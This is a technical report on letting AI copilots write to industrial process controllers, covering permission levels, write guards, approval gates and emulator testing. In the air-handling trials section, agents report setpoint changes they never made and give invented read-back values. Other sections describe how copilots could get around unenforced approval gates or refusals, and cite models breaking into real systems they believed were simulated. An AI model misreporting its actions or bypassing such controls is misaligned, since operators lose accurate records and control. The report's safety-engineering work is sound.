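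The maximum age of the data is the error that the plant can tolerate divided by the fastest likely rate of change. The tank's data can be 30 seconds old if the tolerance is 1 °C, but the vessel's can be only one second old if the tolerance is half a bar. The copilot in the example therefore should not use a full reading to advise on the vessel. It would need to read a short list of values that includes the pressure.

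This calculation doesn't work for values that switch between two states. A pump that was running 12 seconds ago may have stopped since, and a tolerance can't account for that error. Setpoints also change abruptly, and a copilot that has missed a reduction may diagnose a heating fault and recommend more steam.

A slow reading also mixes values from different moments. With a limit of 4 requests per second, the first and last registers in a full reading are read almost 10 seconds apart. The copilot might read the steam valve's position before an adjustment and the steam flow after it, and wrongly diagnose a leaking valve. Reading related values in the same request avoids this if they are stored close together in the controller's memory.

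The copilot needs the time of each measurement, and the time at which a cache or replica received it is not a safe substitute. If a sensor's connection fails, a replica may keep copying the last value with a new time stamp each time. The copilot also has to distinguish a missing value from a low one. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, a computer restarted after a software update and reset data on the control system. According to NIST, the safety systems treated the lack of data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs and shut the plant down for 48 hours. A copilot that treats a gap in its cache as a zero could report that a full tank is empty.

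## Levels of write authority, from bounded setpoints to logic downloads

Write access can mean permission to change one temperature setpoint by half a degree or to replace the program that runs a whole production line. A plant that gives a copilot write access has to choose which changes to allow, and its reasons for allowing one may not apply to another.

### From drafts to downloads

The table ranks seven permissions for the heated tank from least to most authority. The ranking depends on how easily someone can reverse a mistake, how soon it affects the process, how much equipment it reaches, and how likely someone is to notice it.

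| Permission | Reversing a mistake | Speed of effect | Equipment affected | Noticing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Discard the draft | None until a person acts | None directly | Depends on the reviewer |
| Setpoint within a band | Restore the old number; the tank follows slowly | At once in the controller, over minutes in the tank | One loop and any loop nested inside it | Fairly easy, since the operator's screen shows setpoint and temperature |
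| Mode or output | Return the loop to automatic | The valve moves at once | One valve or motor, which no longer responds to the temperature | Fairly easy if the screen shows the mode |
| Tuning or alarm limit | Restore the old number, if someone recorded it | At once, but often with no visible result until the next disturbance | One loop or alarm | Hard while the process is calm |
| Device configuration | Reload the old configuration and perhaps recalibrate | At once, or after a download | Every loop, alarm and trend that uses the device | Hard, since a wrongly scaled reading can look normal |
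| Online logic edit | Restore the old logic, if the software still holds it | Usually within one program cycle | Anything the program controls | Hard if the changed line rarely matters |
| Full download | Download the old project, which may lack later changes | Usually after the controller has stopped | Everything the controller runs | The stop is obvious, but a wrong detail may not be |

The order of neighbouring rows could differ at some plants. Moving the steam valve by hand acts faster than changing Kp, which sets how strongly the controller responds to error, but a bad Kp is harder to find. The tank may hold 70 °C until a cold delivery a week later makes the temperature swing, and by then nobody connects the swings with the change to Kp. In a vessel whose pressure can rise by half a bar per second, manual output should probably rank higher, because the operator would have little time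 to react.

Restoring a setpoint's old value does not always undo the effect of changing it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) count a coding agent's changes to a source-code repository as reversible, but not the commands of an agent that controls a chemical process. By that standard, even a setpoint change is irreversible. If the tank's contents spoil at 78 °C, returning to 70 °C doesn't restore them. Setpoint changes rank low in the table only because they are limited to a band, which an engineer can choose so that the tank could stay at either end for a whole shift without lasting harm. Permission to write setpoints without a band would rank far higher.

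Permissions that might look modest separately can be risky in combination. A copilot that can change both the tank's setpoint and its high-temperature alarm could overheat the tank and remove the warning.

### Why a one-word edit can outrank a ten-degree change

Suppose the tank's program closes the steam valve if the temperature exceeds 90 °C or the level falls below 10 per cent. This rule is an interlock, meaning it prevents an unsafe operation, and here it is part of the ordinary control program. While tidying the code, a copilot changes "or" to "and", so the edited program would close the valve only when both conditions are met.

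The new program compiles, the temperature stays at 70 °C, and the screen looks the same. Some weeks later the level drops to 5 per cent while the temperature is still normal. The old program would have closed the valve, but the new one closes it only when both conditions are true, so the valve stays open and the coil heats a nearly empty tank.

If the copilot had instead raised the setpoint from 70 °C to 80 °C, the operator could have seen the new number at once and the rising temperature within minutes. The controller would have kept regulating, and the interlock would still have been in place at 90 °C. Unlike a setpoint change, a logic edit changes how the controller handles every later input. It can also remove the line that caps the setpoint at 75 °C, so in practice permission to edit the logic often includes the more limited permissions.

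Numeric limits don't help here, because swapping "or" and "and" doesn't change a number. Testing can catch the mistake, but only if someone thinks to test a low level at a normal temperature.

A full download ranks higher still because it can replace everything on the controller, including parameter values that operators have retuned. This order ranks permissions, not every use of them. A download that engineers have planned for a shutdown, with the old project at hand, may well be safer than an online edit made in the middle of the night. Some controllers have a physical switch that can block program changes.

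### Published scales of autonomy

Makers of control systems have also published scales, but these measure autonomy rather than write authority. In 2018, Gamer and Isaksson's *Autonomous systems* proposed six levels for ABB, numbered 0 to 5 and modelled on those for self-driving cars. At level 1 the system supports decisions. At level 2 it takes control for a limited time when an operator asks, and at level 3 it takes control in certain situations while people confirm its proposals or act as a fallback. Level 4 gives it full control in certain situations, and level 5 in all of them. The main division is between levels 2 and 3, where people go from active control to a passive role at most.

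Yokogawa's scale also runs from 0 to 5. In *IA2IA, what it means*, level 2 is a conventionally automated plant under human oversight, level 3 adds some components that can adapt to situations they weren't programmed to handle, and a level 5 plant needs no people. According to *What is IA2IA?*, most workflows are still automated or semi-autonomous, which means level 2 or 3.

Neither scale ranks the changes themselves. An operator might ask a copilot to raise a tank's temperature by one degree or to download a new program. Both could count as level 2 on ABB's scale, because the operator starts and supervises the action. The scale also fits configuration work poorly. In *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese places the start-up phase, when operators configure and optimise, at level 0, where a human controls everything.

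Software can also have a lot of authority with very little autonomy. In *Autonomous systems*, a follow-up five years later, Isaksson and Gamer describe a one-button start-up for a Norwegian gas field that saves about 5,000 operator clicks. It automates what people had learned over years of running oil and gas platforms.

Research on agents tends to rank them by ability rather than write authority. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels, from tool assistance to self-evolution, based on what an agent can accomplish. An assistant at the lowest level calls tools on explicit instruction, but the definition does not exclude tools that write to a controller.

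Zheng and colleagues avoid this confusion by using two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows. The agent's ability sets the upper limit on its permission, and the company chooses a level within that limit according to risk, reversibility and accountability. ExxonMobil applied this to a copilot for oil and gas fields, where engineers review about 20,000 written reports a year. The copilot can plan and call tools, which would qualify it for supervised action, but the company keeps it advisory-only because its conclusions often need an engineer's judgement and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, also makes this distinction, noting that an agent does not gain write authority by becoming better at choosing its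 own diagnostic queries.

ExxonMobil's scale still puts all supervised action at one level, whether the agent changes a setpoint or a program. A plant would need to specify both what the agent may change and how closely it is supervised.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, Lee and White (2024) and colleagues at the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort AI systems by their autonomy and by how serious a failure would be. Among systems whose failure would be serious, they separate those whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from those where verification may take too long. There is usually time to test a proposed logic edit, but often not a setpoint change made in response to a disturbance. This may help explain why vendors have started with write access to project files, even though a logic error can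 do more damage than a wrong setpoint.

### The write guard as an algorithm

For setpoints, a plant can enforce the limits with a write guard, software outside the model that checks every command before it reaches the controller. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used one on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The steps below broadly follow theirs, but the limits are invented for the heated tank, which starts the shift at 70 °C. In these steps, s is the current setpoint and v is the requested one.

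1. Refuse the command unless the tag is on the copilot's list. Only the tank's temperature setpoint is.
2. Refuse it unless 65 ≤ v ≤ 75.
3. Refuse it if a person has written to the plant in the past 60 minutes.
4. Refuse it if the step, |v − s|, exceeds 1 °C.
5. Refuse it if the step plus all the copilot's changes in the past hour exceed 2 °C.
6. Refuse it if the step plus all its changes this shift exceed 3 °C.
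7. Refuse it if less than 15 minutes have passed since its last change.
8. Write v to the controller.
9. Read the setpoint back and compare it with v.
10. Record the command and the result. Do this for refused commands too, with the reason.

A request for 78 °C fails at step 2 and one for 73 °C at step 4. A request for 71 °C passes, but a second for 72 °C a minute later fails at step 7. The limits depend on one another. Without a waiting time, the copilot could get around the step limit by sending several small changes. The hourly limit alone would let it reach either end of the range within three hours, but the cumulative limit stops it 3 °C from where it started.

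The lockout in step 3 keeps the copilot from overruling the operator. Without it, if an operator lowers the setpoint because the tank smells scorched, a copilot still pursuing its earlier goal might put it back.

A guard that limits how far an agent can move a setpoint can count either total movement or net change. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, an agent raised a humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 per cent and then lowered it to 5.5, a total movement of 1.5 points but a net change of only half a point. If the guard counts total movement, the agent can use up its allowance and then be unable to correct its own mistake. Counting only net change avoids this but lets the agent raise and lower the setpoint indefinitely. One solution is to count all movement away from the starting value and exempt moves back towards it.

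The guard also has to keep these totals itself, so that restarting the agent doesn't reset them. It must handle requests one at a time, or two could both pass the check before either is added to the totals.

The limits needed vary with the equipment. The guard in *APEXA* (2026), a system for controlling instruments at a synchrotron, checks the speed and duration of motor commands, whether they stay within travel limits, and whether they move the motor more than half its range. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), the agent's commands to a coating machine take the same path as those from the operator's panel, so an interlock that blocks an operator's command also blocks the agent's. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation research, lists hard-coded limits outside the model among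 the minimum requirements for deployment. The process-industry association NAMUR has a recommendation for checking actions proposed by outside software before those actions enter core control, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

### Fourteen runs on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim's plant dries and conditions the air in a test chamber, as industrial dry rooms require. The plant is commercial equipment controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. Most of the study concerns what an agent needs to know about a plant. The researchers wrote a description of about 45,000 characters, covering the sensors, their known faults and how the machines affect one another. In nine tasks that replayed past records, four models given this description avoided the most tempting misjudgement 80.2 per cent of the time, up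 from 60.5 per cent.

They then let agents change one setpoint per run on the live plant. In eight runs, the agent had to use a humidity setpoint to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to use the supply air setpoint to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and some of the dew-point runs used gpt-5.6-sol. The software prompted the agent every ten minutes and restored the original setpoint at the end.

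The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after 57 to 65 minutes. Both failed runs began on weekdays, after other users' experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes because the guard had refused five commands in a row.

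In all, 61 commands reached the guard, which refused 25 of them:

- 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow.
- 9 exceeded the cumulative limit.
- 1 exceeded the step limit.

The researchers told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use or what the limits were. The agents learned these from refusals, so the 41 per cent refusal rate is not an error rate. Eleven of the 15 disallowed requests were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with the supply air. The requests made sense for the task but exceeded the agent's permissions. Teaching an agent more about a plant may therefore lead it to try to change more settings.

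The cumulative limit shows how a guard can shape the result. Raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the guard allowed 3 °C of change in total:

3 × 0.15 = 0.45 °C
3 × 0.20 = 0.60 °C

Joo and Kim put the achievable rise at about 0.5 °C, slightly below the 0.6 °C they had asked for, which would take 3 to 4 °C of setpoint change. The band began at 0.3 °C, so an agent could succeed without reaching 0.6 °C, but one that took that target literally would keep requesting setpoint changes. In the run that ended early, the agent kept requesting them after it had used up its allowance.

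The chamber is also slow, with a time constant of about three hours. If it behaves like a simple first-order system, only about 5 per cent of a change's final effect appears in the first ten minutes. An agent that checks every ten minutes sees almost no response and may raise the setpoint again. The cumulative limit caps the total increase from these repeated changes.

Under the same assumption, even a 3 °C change made all at once should take about two hours to warm the chamber by 0.3 °C, yet four runs reached that increase in about one hour. Either the chamber responds faster at first than these round figures imply, or it was already warming for other reasons and the agents caused less of the increase. The study reports no comparison runs without an agent. The closest is the failed run in which the agent did nothing, but the chamber was unusually warm when that run started.

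The agents' reports were less reliable than their actions. In at least four runs they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it sent no commands, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. When it twice saw that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. An operator who relied on its messages could have believed that the chamber was under active control when the agent was sending no commands. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 per cent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had just received, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for gpt-5.6-sol. Joo and Kim conclude that the guard's log should be the record of what happened.

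During the runs, no setpoint changed except through the guard. This is good evidence for the list of allowed tags and the cumulative limit, which accounted for nearly all the refusals. The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker, because no person wrote to the plant during any run, so the lockout was never triggered, and the guard never refused a write for exceeding the hourly limit or ignoring the waiting time. The study covers one plant and two tasks, with one setpoint per run. It therefore supports bounded setpoints, the lowest form of write access in the ranking, but provides no evidence about tuning, device configuration or logic.

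### Values that are in range but wrong

A write guard of this kind can't determine whether a permitted value suits the situation. The coating-machine paper states that its safety layer "has no model of the deposition process". *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a guard for a quantum-physics laboratory whose scope likewise excludes checking whether an experiment is sensible.

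Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, show why better limits don't solve this. They collected 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one state of the machine and unsafe in another:

| Command | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Set pump speed to 90 per cent | The container holds 500 g | It holds 3,850 g |
| Set mixer speed to 350 rpm | The tank is 50 per cent full | It is 5 per cent full |
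| Switch the heater on | The temperature is 40 °C | It is 92 °C |

A check that receives only the command has to give the same answer in both states, so it gets one of them wrong. Guessing doesn't help. If the check allows the command with probability q, it is right in the safe state with probability q and in the unsafe state with probability 1 − q, so on average it gets

q + (1 − q) = 1

answer right out of two. The same reasoning applies to the write guard for the heated tank. It knows the requested value, the current setpoint and the recent changes, but not whether the tank is empty.

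The remedy is to give the guard the machine's state and rules that use it. Taukoor and colleagues tested this on four small open-weight language models. Without the state, none could reliably separate the pairs. One model allowed every command, and another denied every command. With the rules and the state, the best model got 13 of the 15 pairs right and the others got 11, 4 and 0. An ordinary program that applied the rules was bound to get all 15, because the same rules defined the correct answers, but its result is still a reason to write such checks in code rather than give them to a second model. The researchers wrote most of the rules themselves and ran no commands on equipment, so the scores don't show how often such cases arise in a plant.

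Rules only cover situations that somebody has foreseen. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, measured what models do in unforeseen situations. In Xia's design, a digital twin between the agents and the equipment provides the agents with a text description of the current state and a list of functions they can call. On a laboratory production line, agents planned action sequences for 50 requests, and 88 per cent of the sequences ran successfully.

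Another test used 100 situations, each with one correct command. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got every routine case right but only 41 per cent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one example, a conveyor would not move forward, and the model reversed it to clear a jam that might not have existed. The correct response was to alert a supervisor. Reversing is a normal command, so a guard with fixed limits would have allowed it.

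Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from the system, raised GPT-4o's score to 100 per cent in both groups. Three of the other four models reached 91 to 97 per cent on the exceptions, while the fourth fell from 19 to 9 per cent. Xia recommends fine-tuning only where engineers can describe the range of inputs the agent will meet, and unexpected faults are hard to describe in advance. The thesis concludes that people should keep reviewing the agents' decisions.

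Some functions in Xia's design run a single motor, while others, such as transporting a workpiece, combine many actions. A guard that receives only the larger function's name can't check the individual steps, so the plant should rank permission to call that function by the most powerful action it contains.

Simulation can catch some mistakes that no one has written a rule for, such as a target that looks harmless now but would cause trouble in 20 minutes. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a model set new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, while conventional controllers moved the valves. Before each change, a checking program copied the state of the column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets and tested the result against nine constraints. If the copy broke any of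 them, the program kept the last accepted targets.

The check greatly reduced the worst failures. Under one set of operating conditions, it cut the accumulated error in the worst run from 11.46 to 0.77. But it also blocked sound proposals. In a larger test, 534 of its 590 interventions came when the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, which left even a well-behaved agent no margin. The check also assumes that the material entering the column won't change during the next 30 minutes. Because the column was a simulation, the copy matched it perfectly, which no model of a real plant would do.

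Rosenthal's results suggest that write permission should depend on the situation as well as the setting. When conditions were far from normal, the agent without the check reached new targets with at most 36 per cent of a conventional optimiser's accumulated error. When it had to hold a target against a disturbance, its accumulated error was about ten times the optimiser's. A plant might therefore let an agent write setpoints during a product change and withdraw the permission once the process is steady.

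## Designing human approval of proposed changes

The write guard for the heated tank blocks a setpoint change from 70 °C to 73 °C in one step, even if an operator who knew the reason would approve it. An approval gate lets a person decide such cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for governing business agents, uses code outside the model to classify every proposed action as authorised, needing approval or denied. For the tank, such a gate would allow a half-degree change without approval. It would send the change to 73 °C to an operator, because that change exceeds the step limit but stays within the permitted range. It would reject a change to 78 °C without offering it for approval.

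### From proposal to rollback

Suppose a batch is thicker than usual and the copilot proposes 73 °C so that it will pump properly. The change then goes through eight steps:

1. Proposal. The copilot sends the gate a structured request with the controller, the tag, the old and new values, its reason and the effect it expects.
2. Automatic checks. The gate confirms that the setpoint is still 70 °C, that 73 °C is within range and that the tank isn't nearly empty.
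3. Simulation. A model of the tank runs ahead under the new setpoint, and the gate checks the result against the plant's limits.
4. Display. The operator sees "70 → 73 °C", the reason, the expected effect and the simulation result.
5. Decision. An operator with authority over the tank accepts or rejects the change under their own login.
6. Execution. The gate repeats the automatic checks and writes 73 to the controller.
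7. Read-back. The gate reads the setpoint at once and the temperature some minutes later.
8. Rollback. If the tank doesn't respond as expected, the gate restores 70 °C or alerts the operator.

The automatic checks run before the human decision so that operators don't spend time reviewing requests that the plant's rules already exclude.

A simulation can test more than whether a value stays within its limits. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a framework for machines that move flexible material from one roll to another. Before a change proposed by a model can reach the hardware, a simulation must show that the change respects every limit (including how fast motor torque may change), doesn't make control worse, and keeps the controller stable even if the simulation is somewhat wrong. A change that makes a tank's temperature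 swing within its permitted band, for example, could pass the first test and fail the second.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose responses to faults, and each proposal is checked against interlocks and operating limits and tested in simulation. If a plan fails, the agents try again, and if they find no valid plan in time, a separate safety system takes over. The researchers tested this only on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, so their results don't cover errors in the plant model.

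At the display step, the operator should see the difference between what the controller is running now and what it would run after the change. For a setpoint, this means showing the current and proposed values. A program needs a comparison with the live controller as well as between versions of the project file, because a download may also overwrite tuning values that an operator changed on the controller. The expected effect should be specific enough for the gate to check, such as "73 °C within ten minutes, with the steam valve below 60 per cent".

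When rolling back a setpoint change, the gate should restore the old value only if the controller still has the value the gate wrote. If an operator has since lowered the tank to 68 °C, restoring 70 °C would overrule them. Before a program edit, the gate has to save the running program and its current values. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep a record of a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

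### Fitting the gate into management of change

Plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals in the United States already have a procedure for approving changes. The process safety rule of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. It exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. The procedures must address five matters before any change, and an approval gate can supply part of the material for each:

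| Matter in the OSHA rule | What the gate can supply | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | The copilot's reason and the data behind it | Check that the reason is true |
| Impact on safety and health | Results of limit checks and simulation | Consider hazards that the simulation leaves out |
| Changes to operating procedures | A list of procedures that mention the old value | Rewrite them |
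| Time period | A start time and an end time | Decide whether the change should be temporary |
| Authorisation | The approver's identity and role | Decide who may approve what |

The employer must also inform and train the affected operators and maintenance workers before the changed part of the process starts up. If an operator accepts a logic edit during the night shift, that may cover the authorisation, but the day shift still needs training. A logic edit on such a plant therefore needs the full procedure first, and the gate then ensures that the program going to the controller is the one people reviewed.

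If the operating procedure already allows 65 to 75 °C, moving a tank's setpoint to 73 °C changes neither the procedure nor the equipment, and most plants would treat it as normal operation. But letting a copilot make such moves by itself changes how people run the process, so the plant should put that capability through management of change once, when introducing it.

CISA and its partners make a similar recommendation for advisory systems, whose recommendations can go into a plant's existing change management process. The security standard for plant owners, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), sets requirements for change control, separation of duties and multiple approvals. It makes the owner ultimately accountable for secure operation even where suppliers do much of the work, so buying an approval gate from a vendor doesn't transfer that accountability.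 For industrial systems where a failure would have moderate or high impact, the NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3* requires owners to test, validate and document changes before finalising them.

A copilot can fill in a change form in seconds, which is convenient but risky. Writing the technical basis by hand used to make an engineer think the change through. A fluent paragraph from a model may look as if someone has done that thinking.

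### Tying approval to one exact change

An operator might approve a change to 73 °C and the copilot might then send 75 °C, which is also within range. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions to prevent this kind of failure. An agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which a customer's approval code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

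Their design puts each request into a standard form and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. The approver's device signs the digest, and the gateway executes the request it stored earlier, ignoring any later version from the agent. Each approval works only once. The researchers could measure whether an action could change after approval in eight existing agent frameworks, and in four of them it could.

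The request for the tank should include the controller's identity, the unit and the old value as well as the number 73. Otherwise an approval for tank 1 might also work for tank 2.

An approval should also expire. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a short-lived pass for a single action. Trusted software compares the pass with the final request just before execution, and a changed request needs a new approval. In a plant, changes in the process matter more than elapsed time, so the approval for the tank might last ten minutes but lapse earlier if the setpoint changes, the level drops below 50 per cent or someone switches the loop to manual.

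If the conditions for an approval to remain valid are too tight, operators have to approve the same change repeatedly. If they are too loose, an old approval can take effect after the process has changed. For some processes, no conditions avoid both problems. If the pressure in a vessel can rise by half a bar per second, a decision based on the current pressure may be out of date before the operator has finished reading. A plant has to leave such corrections to the controller or approve a range of them in advance.

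The gate should build the approval display from the stored request and label the copilot's explanation as the copilot's own. If the copilot writes the whole message, it can describe a three-degree change as "a small adjustment", and the operator approves that description rather than the actual change. Kodathala and colleagues tested both approaches with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of harmful requests when the agent wrote the text and 98 per cent when the gate wrote it. With the gate's text, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results support the design but don't show how often a tired operator would notice a wrong value.

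### Who holds the controller's login

Everything above depends on the copilot having no other way to write. An enforced approval gate holds the controller's login and makes the change itself. With an unenforced gate, the copilot only reports that approval was given, as with ignition-mcp's confirm flag, which the copilot sets itself. While the copilot behaves well, both gates look the same to the operator, who answers a question before the change happens. An engineer can tell them apart by instructing the copilot, on a test system, to write a value without asking. If the value changes, the gate depends on the copilot's cooperation.

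*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes software that authorises an agent's actions. The software identifies the agent from its encrypted connection, so the agent can't simply claim to be another one, and it refuses any type of action it doesn't recognise. But in the paper's example of an agent trying to send an email, the decision goes back to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". If a plant's copilot worked this way and also had the controller's login, it could proceed after a refusal.

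The agent must not be able to give the approval either. An agent that can operate the mouse on the operator's workstation could click "approve" even if the gate's password is well protected. Moving the approval to a phone avoids this, but Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device over a trusted confirmation window on the same computer. So a control room could probably keep approvals on the operator's screen, provided the agent can't control that screen.

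Malyszko suggests in Automation World that plants build the approval step with a low-code workflow engine, which lets engineers connect data, models and human decisions by drag and drop. The approval step then runs outside the model and takes little effort to build. However, a copilot with permission to edit the workflow could bypass the step, and it is plausible that a copilot would have this permission where engineers also use it to build workflows.

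A refusal should cover every way of achieving the same result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* prohibits an agent from getting around a denial through another tool or agent, and requires the control software to recheck permissions whenever one agent hands work to another. If the gate refuses the tank's new setpoint, the copilot shouldn't be able to get the same result by changing the recipe.

High-impact changes may need a second approver. The IEC 62443 series includes dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process, but only at the highest of its four security levels. For a change to the tank's interlock, a process engineer and a control engineer would be a better pair than two operators on the same shift, because they would look for different mistakes. The gate has to check that the approvals come from two people and not from one person with two accounts. A second approval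 takes time, and at night there may be nobody to give it, so plants should exempt emergency actions by operators.

### No answer, or a withdrawn approval

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, requires an action to wait for a decision and limits how long actions can be held. Actions that depend on a held action also wait, while unrelated ones can continue. If too many actions are waiting, the software refuses new ones.

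When the time runs out, the gate should treat the missing answer as a refusal. The tank then stays at 70 °C under its ordinary controller, which is safe, though the thick batch pumps slowly. Doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the copilot has proposed opening a vent because pressure is rising. The plant still needs alarms, interlocks and a safety instrumented system that work without approval. If missing one of the copilot's messages would put the plant in danger, the copilot has become part of the plant's safety arrangements.

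Withdrawing an approval is harder once the change has begun, because a machine can't always stop safely halfway through an action (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, in *Physical AI Safety*). The article distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. An action can be safe but no longer authorised, so an emergency stop may be the wrong response.

Suppose an operator lets the copilot transfer the tank's contents by opening the outlet valve and starting a pump. If the operator withdraws the approval, the right response depends on how far the transfer has gone:

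| State when approval ends | Planned exit |
|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | Cancel the request |
| Valve open, pump off | Close the valve |
| Valve open, pump running | Stop the pump, then close the valve |
| Transfer complete | Leave everything as it is and inform the operator |

In the third case, closing the valve first would leave the pump running against a closed pipe. The exit also involves writing to equipment, so someone has to approve it in advance, along with the transfer. The gate or the controller should carry it out, because the copilot no longer has permission to act.

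Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define suitable exits, but that engineers should verify which situations they cover. The article recommends withdrawing permission at random points during tests, comparing the machine's behaviour with the plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the equipment. That delay can be long. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, the software checks a kill switch at every request, so a revoked agent is stopped at its next request. But if the copilot has already started a 20-minute sequence in the PLC, it may make no further requests, and the sequence will run to the end unless the controller can abort it.

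### Testing on an emulated controller

Siemens' PLCSIM and Rockwell's Logix Echo simulate a PLC on an ordinary computer, so an engineer can test a copilot's edit before approving its download to the real PLC. The engineer loads the edited program, sets the inputs that would come from sensors, and checks the outputs that would go to valves and motors.

An emulator can expose the copilot's accidental change from "or" to "and" in the tank's interlock by running the old and new programs on the same inputs:

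| Temperature above 90 °C | Level below 10 per cent | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Valve may open | Valve may open |
| Yes | No | Valve closes | Valve may open |
| No | Yes | Valve closes | Valve may open |
| Yes | Yes | Valve closes | Valve closes |

The programs differ in two of the four cases, and the gate could show the reviewer just those two. Because every case is tested, nobody has to think of trying a low level at a normal temperature. But the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no input, so 20 inputs give 2²⁰, or about a million, cases. Testing them all at 10 milliseconds each takes almost three hours. Timers and counters make a complete test impractical because the output then also depends on earlier inputs, so someone has to choose which cases to test.

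A copilot can help choose the tests for a proposed change. *Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) gives factory agents the task of finding what could go wrong before installation, but not of approving the result. It would be sensible for a different model or a person to choose some of the tests, since a copilot that misunderstood an interlock when it edited the code may misunderstand it again when it tests the code.

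An emulator runs the controller's program but doesn't simulate the plant. Unless it is connected to a model of the process, a tank's temperature changes only when the engineer types in a new number. An emulator also may not reproduce the timing of an old, busy controller. CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems in simple setups first, then in more realistic ones, including real hardware connected to a simulated process. They say virtual controllers are useful for speeding up tests that don't need to model physical effects. The same order would work for a copilot's program edits, as long as the test begins with the program and settings that are actually in the controller.

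### Mistaking the plant for the emulator

An emulator is useful because it resembles the real controller, but that resemblance also means people and agents can confuse the two. Both can have the same program, tag names and even network address. If an engineer mistakes the emulator for the plant, a correction never reaches the process. The opposite mistake is worse, because an agent that treats the plant as the emulator may force inputs, trip interlocks or download unfinished code to a running machine.

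*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left those systems reachable.

The test computer should have no network route to the plant, and the agent's emulator login should not work on a real controller, because a sentence in the prompt can't make an environment safe. The gate can also check a certificate or serial number before each write, since copying a project doesn't copy the hardware it runs on. An approval for the emulator should name the emulator, so that moving the same change to the plant requires a new decision. Coloured banners help people notice which system is open, but they don't stop a program from writing to the wrong one.

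### A third of the shift

Suppose a copilot makes 60 proposals in a 12-hour shift and the operator needs four minutes for each:

60 × 4 = 240 minutes, and 240 / 720 = 1/3

If proposals arrive evenly, the operator gets one every 12 minutes and has eight minutes between reviews for everything else. In practice, many would arrive together. If 15 arrive at once during a disturbance, reviewing them takes an hour at four minutes each. If approvals are only useful within ten minutes, the operator finishes two in time. A limit on waiting proposals would help, but Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit within a run in any of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure it.

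The main ways for a plant to reduce the approval load are to batch related proposals, set a minimum expected benefit for the copilot's proposals, or approve a range in advance so that small changes within it need only pass the write guard. The figures in the table are all invented. Of the 60 proposals, 36 are small setpoint changes, 18 are larger setpoint changes and 6 are program edits.

| Method | Review time | What the plant gives up |
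|---|---|---|
| Review every proposal | 240 minutes | A third of the operator's shift |
| Review 12 batches of five, at 8 minutes each | 96 minutes | A separate decision on each change, and speed |
| Drop the 20 proposals with the least expected benefit | 40 × 4 = 160 minutes | Small improvements and some early signs of drift |
| Pre-approve the 36 small changes | 24 × 4 = 96 minutes | An operator's judgement on those 36 changes |

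Batching and pre-approval save the same time here but suit different work. At one proposal every 12 minutes, a batch of five takes 48 minutes to fill, and by then the first proposal may no longer fit the process. The delay hardly matters for renaming tags in a project file, so batching suits engineering work better than live setpoints. A reviewer is also tempted to accept a bad change along with four good ones, unless the gate allows a separate answer for each.

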